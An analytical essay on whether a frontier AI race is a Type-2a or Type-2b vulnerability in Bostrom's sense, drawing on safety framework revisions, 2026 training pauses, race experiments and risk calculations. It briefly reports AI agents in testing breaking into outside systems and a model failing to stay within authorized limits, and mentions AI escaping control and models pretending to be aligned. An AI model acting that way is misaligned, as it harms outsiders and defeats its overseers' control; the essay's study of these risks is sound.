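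OpenAI has since published a separate document on legal requirements, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which calls the Preparedness Framework the company's foundation for managing the most serious risks. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so the clause may change. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

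A clause that allows OpenAI to relax its safety standards is weaker evidence than an actual relaxation would be, but it does show that OpenAI thought a rival's conduct might give it reason to relax them. If OpenAI used the clause as written, it would have to announce this, and that would be the clearest case yet of competition reducing a safety margin.

### Less time for testing

Testing takes time, so competition should affect it early. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), published the week OpenAI revised its safety framework, describes the company as relying more on automated evaluations to speed up product development, though it had not abandoned tests led by people. Particle.news' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions* mentions criticism of compressed safety testing and of OpenAI's decision to release GPT-4.1 without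 a safety report. This evidence is thin, because automated tests might find the same problems in less time, and a missing report doesn't show that the company skipped the tests.

According to its own list of revisions, Anthropic doubled one of the intervals that trigger a full assessment of a model in October 2024, from three months' worth of improvements to six. It also dropped a fixed safety buffer meant to ensure that tests gave warning well before a model became dangerous. Anthropic said that the shorter interval had made its teams favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones, and that the science was too immature to justify a precise buffer. Both changes give a developer more freedom to move quickly, but the first could also have made the tests better.

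### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in the summer of 2026, after AI agents they were testing broke into other organizations' systems. OpenAI stopped some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) until 28 August, as it described in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

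The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI went further in September, saying after another incident that it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

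These decisions are evidence against the view that competition prevents any developer from slowing down alone. A delay of a few weeks may do a company little harm, but it can lose customers and part of its lead by cancelling a release. The decisions are also compatible with the formal race models, some of which predict that a developer will hold back alone once the danger is high enough.

The pauses don't show that competition had left the companies' safety margins intact, though. A safety margin is supposed to prevent incidents, and these pauses came after incidents had occurred. Much of the harm from an agent that attacks outsiders also falls on its developer, through lawsuits, investigations and lost trust. The race argument is mainly about risks that a developer can pass on to others, and a company might respond much less readily to those.

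### Calls to slow down together

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that the heads of several rival companies soon backed the idea, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they asked Washington to back work with other countries on the tools that pacing would need.

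Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match that commitment. Neither company promised to slow down if its competitors did not.

If the executives mean what they say, they would go more slowly together than they are willing to go alone, as the race models predict. Their support for pacing is therefore evidence of competitive pressure as well as concern for safety. But calling for a joint slowdown commits a company to little until someone enforces the slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh also cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies' profits.

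The White House accord that followed at the end of September may lead its signatories to keep larger safety margins. But NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a signatory that fell behind could ignore it.

### What would show that competition was the cause?

A developer might drop a precaution because it fears a rival, finds the precaution too expensive, or now thinks the risk is lower, or it might do so by mistake, and outsiders often can't tell which. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. The standard already didn't cover theft by the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the revision extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers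 of users getting around its safeguards. Because Anthropic first applied the standard to its models that same month, a sceptic could suspect that full compliance with the original version would have been too slow or too expensive, and Anthropic's explanation doesn't rule this out.

Later behaviour would be more informative. If Anthropic gave up a safeguard because of its rivals, we would expect it to restore the safeguard once those rivals adopt it or Anthropic has a clear lead. If the reason was cost, the safeguard will probably stay off. Anthropic's new policy makes this unusually easy to check because it commits the company to stronger precautions in those same circumstances. If a company dropped a precaution because the risk looked lower, it should be able to point to evidence of this from before the decision, and it would have dropped the precaution even if its rivals had not been advancing.

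The type of precaution a developer cuts can also suggest why it was cut. Competition mostly threatens precautions that delay a release, while a need to save money threatens expensive ones even if they delay nothing. Some cuts fit neither explanation. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped guaranteeing all its regular staff access to unredacted reports on the risks of its models, and now guarantees it to at least 200 employees. This weakens a check on the company but would hardly speed up a launch, and Anthropic said the change was needed to protect sensitive information.

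Timing could help show whether competition caused the cuts if outsiders had enough cases. One rushed release just after a rival's launch might be a coincidence, but a pattern of companies cutting safety margins more whenever they fell behind would be harder to explain away. Even then, the motive might be earlier revenue, which a developer with no rivals would also want. Internal schedules and messages from before a decision would be the best evidence of what the company was worried about.

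A company's own explanation deserves only some weight, because blaming competitors makes weakening a promise look unavoidable. However, Williams and Freund report that Anthropic's admission led some people to lose trust in its commitments, which makes the admission more credible.

### A race between players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online and asked each to play a company in a technological race. In each round, a player moved one step by choosing Safe or one and a half steps by choosing Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 points, worth £2.

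Unsafe choices added to the risk of a setback that would wipe out all of a winner's earnings from the race. Someone who always chose Unsafe faced a 10, 60 or 90 per cent risk, depending on the group. The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, excluding the first round.

| Highest possible risk of a setback | Players | Average share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
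| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |
| All groups | 338 | 58.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The clearest pattern came from a later, exploratory analysis, which found that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just done so.

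The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. If both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would turn a 50 per cent chance into 57 per cent. This result was only just statistically significant, and was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, that those further ahead were more likely to choose it again.

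The experiment also can't show how much unsafe behaviour competition causes overall, because every player had a rival. Choosing Unsafe earned a player 1.4 points more per round whatever the opponent did, so players might have chosen it even without a race. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI developer can impose much of its risk on the public. The finding that people copy an opponent's unsafe choices is more relevant to real companies. Williams and Freund fear something similar among developers, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and could treat its weaker promises as a reason to weaken their own.

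### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed experts between September and November 2025. On average, they estimated a 16.6 per cent chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were (95 per cent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6). On the survey's five-point scale of expected severity, competition tied for first with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

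These figures are experts' forecasts, so they are poor evidence that developers have already cut their safety margins. The experts were given a description stating that racing increases the risk of unsafe releases, so they were estimating how large the danger is, not whether racing causes it. They rated only subjects they claimed to know about, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

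The survey also counted disasters that caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, while Bostrom's threshold would now require over a thousand times as many deaths. Forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, one of which required 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for 2030.

The experts thought that practical, cost-effective precautions by companies and governments would lower the 16.6 per cent to 7 per cent. This was one of the largest reductions among the 24 risks, although the study notes that risks with higher starting estimates had further to fall. If the experts are right, such precautions could remove more than half of the danger from competition without the drastic changes to world order that Bostrom has in mind.

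## Are a handful of frontier developers "a great many actors"?

Frontier developers are probably not "a great many actors". There are between five and about twenty of them, depending on the definition, and one leading company's choices can still affect how dangerous the race is. Bostrom classified a race to build superintelligent AI as Type-2a. The best argument for Type-2b is that each company depends on a huge number of employees, investors, suppliers and customers whose individual choices hardly matter, but the same is true of any large organization, including the governments in Bostrom's Type-2a examples.

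### Castle Bravissimo

Bostrom's reasoning about AI races starts with nuclear tests. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, confirmed this. In 1954 American scientists expected a bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would not contribute. Bostrom imagines that the earlier scientists had made an equally easy mistake, and that the atmosphere could ignite. In this scenario, which he calls "Castle Bravissimo", life on Earth ends in 1945.

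If nobody had reason to expect the danger, this would be a Type-0 disaster. The comparison with AI depends on the version in which the project's leaders know of a 1 per cent risk but test anyway because they fear a German bomb. They would presumably prefer that everyone wait, but they can't make Germany wait, so Bostrom counts this version as Type-2a.

Hitler may have been less reckless than the Americans feared. Bostrom cites an account by Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, which suggests that the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed a runaway reaction with Hitler, and that this may have dampened Hitler's enthusiasm for the bomb. If so, the Americans would have risked the planet to beat a rival who was wary of taking the same risk.

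Bostrom applies this reasoning to AI in note 29 of his paper. Competition could force a leading developer to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. As with the bomb, one project can endanger everyone, and its leaders have an ordinary motive to go ahead.

The bomb example is an imperfect model for a vulnerability, since a single 1 per cent gamble would leave civilization intact 99 times out of 100. The hypothesis requires devastation to be extremely likely, so an AI race fits better if the risk is much larger or developers take it repeatedly. Note 29 also claims only that a race "could" produce a Type-2a vulnerability, and it doesn't consider whether a more crowded race might become Type-2b. (*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also uses the label "Type 2a" for unsafe development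 races, but as part of a separate classification, so it isn't independent support for Bostrom's.)

### How many developers are there?

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the AI industry, attributes the world's most powerful AI systems to "a handful of companies and research labs" on its page *Leading AI companies*. It estimates the computing power of five of them: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. All five are American or American-owned.

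Which developers belong to this group is a matter of judgment. Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a database of developers near the frontier, has no formal criteria for inclusion and omits the Chinese company Alibaba for lack of data. Test scores suggest a somewhat wider group. In spring 2026, Google, Anthropic and Meta each had a model within five points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. Three Chinese developers, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, were within ten points. The margins of error for Moonshot's model and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap, so even their order is uncertain.

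Several of the followers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Since January 2026, the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch's index. The gap may be longer for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch estimated it at six to seven months. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

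All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies' internal models are often ahead of their public ones, so the real lag could be longer than the measured one if the leaders hold back more than the followers do.

Counting companies with safety policies gives a larger number but a less relevant group. Sixteen companies agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by the evaluation organization METR. METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes twelve that had published one by late 2025. Among them are the chipmaker Nvidia and the Korean internet company Naver, which few people would put at the front of the race. The list omits DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, though their models are only months behind.

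Two main states are behind the companies. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a widespread belief in the United States that the country is already racing China, but they think China does not yet seem determined to build superintelligence. If they are right, the main race may currently be among a few companies in one country.

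### Is twenty a great many?

Bostrom doesn't say how many actors count as "a great many", but he indicates the rough scale. He expects the actors in Type-2a cases to be states, perhaps with a few especially powerful non-state actors. In Type-2b cases, the incentives must "have a grip on a substantial fraction of the world population". Twenty developers are far too few by that standard. Even 20,000 would be a tiny fraction of the world's businesses, let alone its people.

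The current number of frontier developers would be too small even on a looser standard than a share of the world's population. One could argue for a looser standard because, if 50,000 factories each released a little of some industrial gas and together ruined the climate, it would be natural to call that Type-2b, even though few people own a factory.

### Would it matter if one of them stopped?

The number of actors matters mainly because a single actor in a large enough group can't change the outcome. Bostrom describes the actors in a Type-2b case as "individually insignificant", and the members of a small group could in principle meet that description.

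An actor can be insignificant because it contributes very little or because someone else would do the same thing in its place. A single driver is insignificant in the first way, since he could drive all his life without noticeably affecting the climate. The second way applies to ten people who each have a key to a dam's floodgates and a reason to open them. Any one of them could flood the valley, but taking away one person's key probably wouldn't prevent the flood.

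Frontier developers are more like the people with keys. If one of the five leaders stopped, the other four would remain. If every developer of closed models stopped, open-weight developers that kept up their pace would match the closed models' level in about four months, though they might take longer if they had been learning from the leaders. Each developer is therefore partly replaceable, but its contribution is still large.

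Even a replaceable developer can make some difference by holding back. In Gan's model of a three-way race, though, a limit adopted by one developer reduced risk by less than a third as much as the same limit would if it bound all three. The model also suggests that one developer's restraint could become even less useful as the field grows, long before there are a great many developers. When one of three developers slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too only if the prize for winning is worth more than 3 times as much as each company's existing business. With five developers the prize has to be worth more than 15 times as much, and with twenty more than 360 times. Below those levels the rivals speed up, which cancels some of the benefit.

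The answer may also differ between leaders and followers. The spring 2026 models from Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai scored within two points of one another on Epoch's index, so losing any one of them might have made little difference to what people could download. The actions of the United States matter much more. Rendall and colleagues urge it to improve AI safety both alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. That advice makes sense only if one country's behaviour can affect whether there is a race.

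### Could one of them cause the devastation alone?

Bostrom draws the line between the two types mainly here, since a Type-2b vulnerability needs no actor with that much power.

Most arguments about the dangers of an AI race assume that one developer could cause a catastrophe on its own. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any company destroys every company's stake. Rendall and colleagues discuss the fear that whoever first builds superintelligence could dominate the world, and the danger that the AI would escape its makers' control and do so instead.

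No developer has yet shown that it could devastate civilization, so today's companies may all be incapable of it. That doesn't make their race Type-2b, because if their combined efforts can't cause devastation either, there is no vulnerability of any type. The type depends on what companies could do at the level of capability that people worry about, and if one company's model could cause a catastrophe then, the race is Type-2a.

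Even if no single AI system could ever cause harm on Bostrom's scale, and only several companies together could, that would not be enough to make the vulnerability Type-2b. Bostrom's murderous regimes also reach that scale only jointly, and he treats them as a special case of Type-2a. On that precedent, a few powerful companies whose harms add up would be Type-2a as well.

### The crowd behind each company

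A defender of the Type-2b label could reply that this counts the wrong actors. A company needs engineers, chips, investment and revenue to train a frontier model, and each comes from many separate decisions. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. A customer who pays $20 a month would cover about one part in 167 million of that annual bill, even if all the money went on computing, so nobody would notice if she cancelled. An engineer who resigns makes more difference, but the company can usually hire another. These people act for pay and convenience, the kinds of motive that Type-2b requires.

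Falling costs may also bring in more developers. Epoch AI scores Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used less than a tenth as much computing power to train its model, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi K2.5 was also below the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations that the EU's AI Act uses to identify models that pose "systemic risks". Newcomers may be able to find the computing power too, since Epoch calculates that the five best-equipped developers probably had access to less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025.

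Counting everyone who contributes would turn almost every Type-2a vulnerability into Type-2b, because an activity can involve many people while only a few are in charge. A nuclear first strike, for example, needs soldiers, engineers and taxpayers. The Manhattan Project depended on a very large workforce, but when Bostrom asks who would decide whether to risk igniting the atmosphere, he considers only its leaders. Most of the project's scientists came to favour international control of nuclear energy, but by then they had little say. Bostrom still describes nuclear weapons as a case with a handful of powerful actors, even though he mentions Daniel Ellsberg's claim that, for part of the Cold War, American authority to launch them extended several levels down the chain of command.

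A few people do seem to be in charge of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026 without first having to persuade millions of customers to cancel. Governments have other points of control, because the two companies own very little of their hardware and rent it from a few providers, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Fossil fuels also pass through a limited number of large producers, but burning them is much more dispersed than training a frontier model.

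This control has gaps. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack clear decision authority, so it may be uncertain who could order a halt in an emergency. More seriously, nobody can recall an open-weight model. As The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out, a developer can't enforce safeguards after people have downloaded its model. It reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI. Executives and governments can therefore stop the training of new models much more easily than the use of old ones. A worldwide halt to training would also need the United States and China to agree, and getting two rivals to agree is a typical Type-2a problem.

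The race is probably best described as a Type-2a vulnerability that a Type-2b process helps fund. Customers and investors, whose individual choices are too small to matter, make it possible for several companies to compete, while a few leaders decide how much risk those companies take. The race would probably slow gradually if public demand fell and money ran short, but it could end almost immediately if the leaders and their governments agreed to stop.

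### What happens as capability spreads?

Whether the race becomes Type-2b as more developers join depends on how much harm each newcomer can do.

Suppose a certain level of AI can devastate civilization, and each developer who reaches it has an independent 5 per cent chance of releasing a fatal system. With five developers, the chance of at least one fatal release is 23 per cent. With fifty, it is 92 per cent. Having many developers makes devastation very likely, but it still takes only one of them to cause it, so their contributions don't add up the way car exhaust does. If the dangerous model is open-weight, anyone who wants to destroy civilization can use it too. The problem then looks like easy nukes, which is Type-1. So the spread of dangerous AI could move the race from Type-2a towards Type-1 without passing through Type-2b.

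The race would become Type-2b only if each developer's share of the danger became small. Gan analyses an extreme case where this could happen, in which every developer immediately publishes its discoveries about capabilities. They all advance together, and each is responsible for only a fraction of the progress. With hundreds of developers, this would look a lot like Type-2b, except that in Gan's model they would no longer want to race. Nobody could get ahead, so going faster wouldn't improve anyone's chance of winning the prize. Extra research would also bring a developer's own arrival forward only slightly, in proportion to its small effect on the danger. The developers would therefore slow to the pace they would choose under a common rule.

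Real open-weight releases differ greatly from this. Developers usually publish a finished model some time after making the discoveries behind it, and they keep other research private, so they can still get ahead. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings without sharing their own.

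## Is a rising chance of catastrophe the same as mounting damage?

A rising chance of catastrophe differs from mounting damage. If each act carries a small chance of causing the whole disaster, most acts do no harm and one does all of it. Damage mounts when every act adds to a stock of it and brings the disaster nearer, as in Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario. An AI race mostly raises the chance of catastrophe, although it can also build up something like a stock of damage when AI capability grows faster than people's knowledge of how to make it safe.

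This keeps the race out of Type-2b unless a slight risk can count as "slightly damaging". It probably can, but there are too few frontier developers for slight risks to add up to a likely catastrophe.

### Adding up risks and adding up damage

Suppose several developers could each cause a catastrophe, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and that they fail independently. Civilization survives only if every one of them avoids disaster, so the chance of catastrophe is

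*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

If five developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 22.6 per cent. Adding the five chances would give 25 per cent, which is slightly too high because it overcounts the cases in which two or more developers fail.

When the danger is spread over time, it is easier to work with the cumulative hazard *H*, the sum of the monthly hazards. The chance of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−*H*). In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 per cent a month for a year gives an *H* of 0.12 and a chance of catastrophe of about 11 per cent.

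Accumulated damage has a different formula. If the actors do damage *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, the stock is

*D* = *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ,

and devastation follows when *D* reaches some threshold. Bostrom's thought experiment about a tempting private action has this form, since civilization is devastated if half the world's population takes it. Below the threshold civilization survives, and above it luck makes no difference.

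Cumulative hazard is a running total of risks taken, and those risks need not leave any damage behind. If the only danger in a training run is that something goes wrong during the run, the world is no worse off once the run has ended safely. The run's risk still counts toward the total, which never falls, so cumulative hazard can look like a stock of damage.

### Would the developers fail together?

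The figure of 22.6 per cent assumes that the developers' failures are independent. If their failures were perfectly correlated, either all five would fail or none would, and the chance of catastrophe would be 5 per cent. This could happen if they all used the same safety method and there was a 5 per cent chance that it didn't work.

AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. This agreement was higher among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

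This shows that two models often make the same mistake when both are wrong, but not that they are wrong on the same questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) provides more direct evidence on that, reporting an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 568 questions. The typical correlation among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. But a bad forecast is very different from a loss of control, so we can't infer from these results how correlated catastrophic failures would be.

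Shared safety methods are a better reason to expect shared failures. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined seven techniques for making AI systems do what their developers intend and seven conditions that could make those techniques fail. They found that the techniques that are cheap and easy to use, such as training a model on human or AI feedback, share almost all their weaknesses. For example, all of them could fail if a model learned early in training to pretend to be aligned. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory and highly uncertain.

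Correlated failures are less reassuring than the fall from 22.6 to 5 per cent suggests. Correlation lowers the risk when a single failure is enough to cause a disaster, but Dung and Mai are mainly worried about layered safeguards, where every layer has to fail. In that case, correlation raises the risk. If ten safeguards each fail a tenth of the time, they all fail together once in ten billion times if they are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

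Both effects matter in an AI race because there are several developers, each with several safeguards. Suppose five developers each have two safeguards, and each safeguard fails 22.4 per cent of the time. If all the failures are independent, each developer has a 5 per cent chance of disaster, and the total risk is 22.6 per cent. If a single shared flaw makes every developer's safeguards fail together, the total risk is 22.4 per cent, which is barely lower. With three safeguards per developer that each fail 36.8 per cent of the time, the total risk is again 22.6 per cent if failures are independent, but a single shared flaw raises it to 36.8 per cent.

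### Why a high risk can make people careless

If four developers each run an independent 5 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe, a fifth that does the same raises the overall chance by 4.1 percentage points. If the other four each run a 50 per cent risk, the fifth adds only 0.3 points. Its own risk is still 5 per cent, but that risk makes a difference only if all the others avoid catastrophe, which is now much less likely. A developer might therefore see little point in being careful when catastrophe is already likely.

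Kerwin (2018), in *Scared Straight or Scared to Death*, found this kind of fatalism in an experiment on HIV in Malawi. A 1 per cent increase in perceived risk reduced risky sex by 2.3 per cent among people who initially thought the risk was lowest, but increased it by 2.9 per cent among those who thought it was highest. Kerwin argues that this can be rational, because someone who is probably already infected has less to lose from taking another risk. In a later version, Kerwin reports that telling people the true risk, which was low, sharply reduced sexual activity among those who had thought it was high.

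Whether fatalism is rational for an AI developer depends on when it gets its reward. In Gan's model, where a catastrophe wipes out every developer's stake, a 5 per cent risk reduces a developer's expected payoff by 5 per cent whether its rivals are careful or reckless, so a high background risk does not justify fatalism. A company that earns profits before the disaster has more reason to be fatalistic. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a constant hazard that neither firm could affect would act like a higher discount rate, which can make pacing harder to sustain but never easier.

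Fatalism also makes it easy to miss how much caution helps when more developers adopt it. The table starts with five developers that each run a 50 per cent risk and shows what happens as more of them reduce it to 5 per cent.

| Developers that have cut their risk to 5% | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| One | 94.1% | 5.9% |
| Two | 88.7% | 11.3% |
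| Three | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| Four | 59.3% | 40.7% |
| Five | 22.6% | 77.4% |

Each developer that becomes careful nearly doubles the chance of survival. But the first to do so lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than 3 percentage points, while the last lowers it by almost 37. A developer that looked only at the first reduction could easily decide that caution wasn't worthwhile, even though the group would be far safer if they all cut their risks.

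### After a lucky escape

If the risk in an AI race comes only from separate, independent acts, surviving them leaves no damage and doesn't make the next act more dangerous. In the same way, a pedestrian who has safely crossed a busy road a thousand times is unharmed, and his next crossing is no riskier than his first. This isn't true when damage accumulates. Someone who has swallowed lead may feel fine, but the lead is still in his body and the next dose adds to it.

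Surviving can even lower the estimated risk if the developers' failures are correlated. Suppose they all use a safety method that might have a fatal flaw. If one of them releases a model safely, that is evidence that the method works, which lowers the estimated risk of the others releasing similar models. But the evidence may not apply to a much more capable model, because the method might fail above some level of capability.

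If all the danger comes from new training runs, it ends when the runs end. If damage has been accumulating, stopping prevents further damage, but the existing damage remains and may get worse for a time if its effects are delayed.

Mounting damage usually gives more warning because people can measure it as it grows. It's much harder to learn the chance of a sudden disaster from a record of success. If every release had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of thirteen safe releases in a row would still be better than even. It would take about 300 safe releases to be 95 per cent confident that the risk of each was below 1 per cent. Scholars still disagree about how dangerous the Cold War was, even though it lasted decades. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on near misses, that the superpowers had less than a 50 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war, but others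 think the risk was always very low.

Accumulated damage can be hard to notice too. In one of Bostrom's scenarios of worse global warming, greenhouse gases build up for a long time without doing much visible harm, then temperatures rise abruptly.

If an AI system caused a sudden catastrophe, investigators might be able to trace it to one developer and perhaps one decision, whereas no one could trace a climate disaster to a single car journey. But the other developers in the race might have taken the same risk and been luckier.

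### Having a dangerous model and building the next one

Stopping an AI race might not end the danger at once, because existing models can be dangerous as well. Gan distinguishes state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, from step hazard, the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. In his model, the hazard at any moment is

λ = (*h* + *kv*) × e^(−*S*).

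Here *h* is the monthly state hazard, *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, *v* is the speed at which capability grows, and *S* is the amount of safety knowledge. During a pause, *v* is zero, so the step hazard disappears. The state hazard remains but falls as safety research continues. Gan assumes that the two hazards contribute equally to the danger of a full-speed takeoff.

Slowing down without stopping can raise the chance of catastrophe if nobody learns anything in the extra time. Suppose the state hazard is 2 per cent a month and reaching the next level of capability adds a step hazard of 0.36, however long it takes. If developers get there in 18 months, the state hazard also adds up to 0.36, and the chance of catastrophe is 51 per cent. If they take 36 months, the accumulated state hazard doubles to 0.72 but the step hazard stays the same, so the chance rises to 66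 per cent.

Safety research can reverse this. If both hazards fall by about 8 per cent a month, the rate of learning in Gan's baseline, and the step hazard is spread evenly over time, the faster schedule has a 31 per cent chance of catastrophe and the slower one 28 per cent. Delay helps much more in Gan's own results, partly because he assumes that three quarters of the hazard in a full-speed takeoff comes in the last three months. A slower developer has had much longer to learn by the time it reaches the most dangerous models.

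### When racing builds up a stock

Racing can also make the future more dangerous by leaving behind a gap between what AI can do and what society can handle safely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this gap remains dangerous even during a pause, until safety catches up.

For example, suppose that capability advances by one unit a year and safety by half a unit, and that the yearly hazard is 10 per cent for each unit of the gap between them. If firms start at the safe level and race for two years, the gap grows to one unit and the cumulative hazard is 0.1. If they then stop, safety takes another two years to catch up, which adds another 0.1, so half of the total hazard comes after the race has stopped.

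In this example, the total chance of catastrophe is 18 per cent if the firms race for two years and 55 per cent if they race for four. Doubling the length of the race quadruples the cumulative hazard, because a wider gap is more dangerous and takes longer to close. Each month of racing therefore does lasting damage, even if nothing goes wrong that month.

This makes racing look more like emitting carbon, but the gap in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends only on the most capable firm. A follower's work adds nothing to the gap unless the follower takes the lead, although it may push the leader to go faster. By contrast, every car adds carbon dioxide to the air, even if other cars emit more.

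In another mixed case, the stock is weakness in society. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a sudden AI takeover with an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which smaller harms weaken institutions and economies until some event triggers a collapse. She imagines a world in 2040 where manipulation, cyberattacks and mass surveillance have become common and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A shock that a healthy society would have survived could then be disastrous. This scenario is closer to Type-2b than the race is, but most of its harms come from how people use AI, and careful developers might not be able to prevent them.

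### Can a slight risk be "slightly damaging"?

Bostrom's paper doesn't settle whether a rising chance of catastrophe counts as mounting damage. He allows a Type-2a harm to be only probable, as in his example of igniting the atmosphere. He also adds up independent chances in his Type-1 example, where each person has a small chance of wanting to blow up a city, so if enough people can do it, someone almost certainly will. But his definition of Type-2b refers to "slightly damaging" actions and doesn't mention risk.

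The main argument against counting risk as damage is that the definition requires devastation to be the combined effect of many actions. If a million people each take a small chance of destroying the world and one of them does it, the other 999,999 did no damage. Counting risk as damage could also blur the distinction between Type-2b and Type-2a.

On the other hand, it would be odd to count probable harm in Type-2a but not in Type-2b. Strictly excluding risks might also exclude some contributions to global warming. A single car journey may add only a small risk of harm, because it does no noticeable damage unless it helps push part of the climate past a tipping point.

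The question is difficult partly because, in the familiar examples, the form of the harm varies with the number of actors. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, the philosopher Toby Ord contrasts nuclear weapons, where a few powerful actors create a small risk of sudden catastrophe, with climate change, where everyone's choices have small effects that add up. But many actors could also create a risk of sudden catastrophe.

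If a cheap household gadget had a one in a billion chance of igniting the atmosphere, and three billion people each bought one, the chance of catastrophe would be 95 per cent. One person's decision not to buy it would make almost no difference, as Bostrom expects in a Type-2b case. Each purchase would cause eight expected deaths in a world of eight billion, which is a terrible number for one gadget but small compared with the total. The other types don't fit. Type-1 doesn't because the buyers have ordinary motives, Type-2a doesn't because it is about powerful actors, and Type-0 doesn't because the buyers would presumably agree to ban the gadget if they could coordinate.

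It therefore seems better to count a slight risk as slight damage, and to read "combined effect" as including a high combined chance of devastation. Bostrom says that a Type-2b case doesn't require an actor who can devastate civilization alone, but that doesn't rule out cases where one exists.

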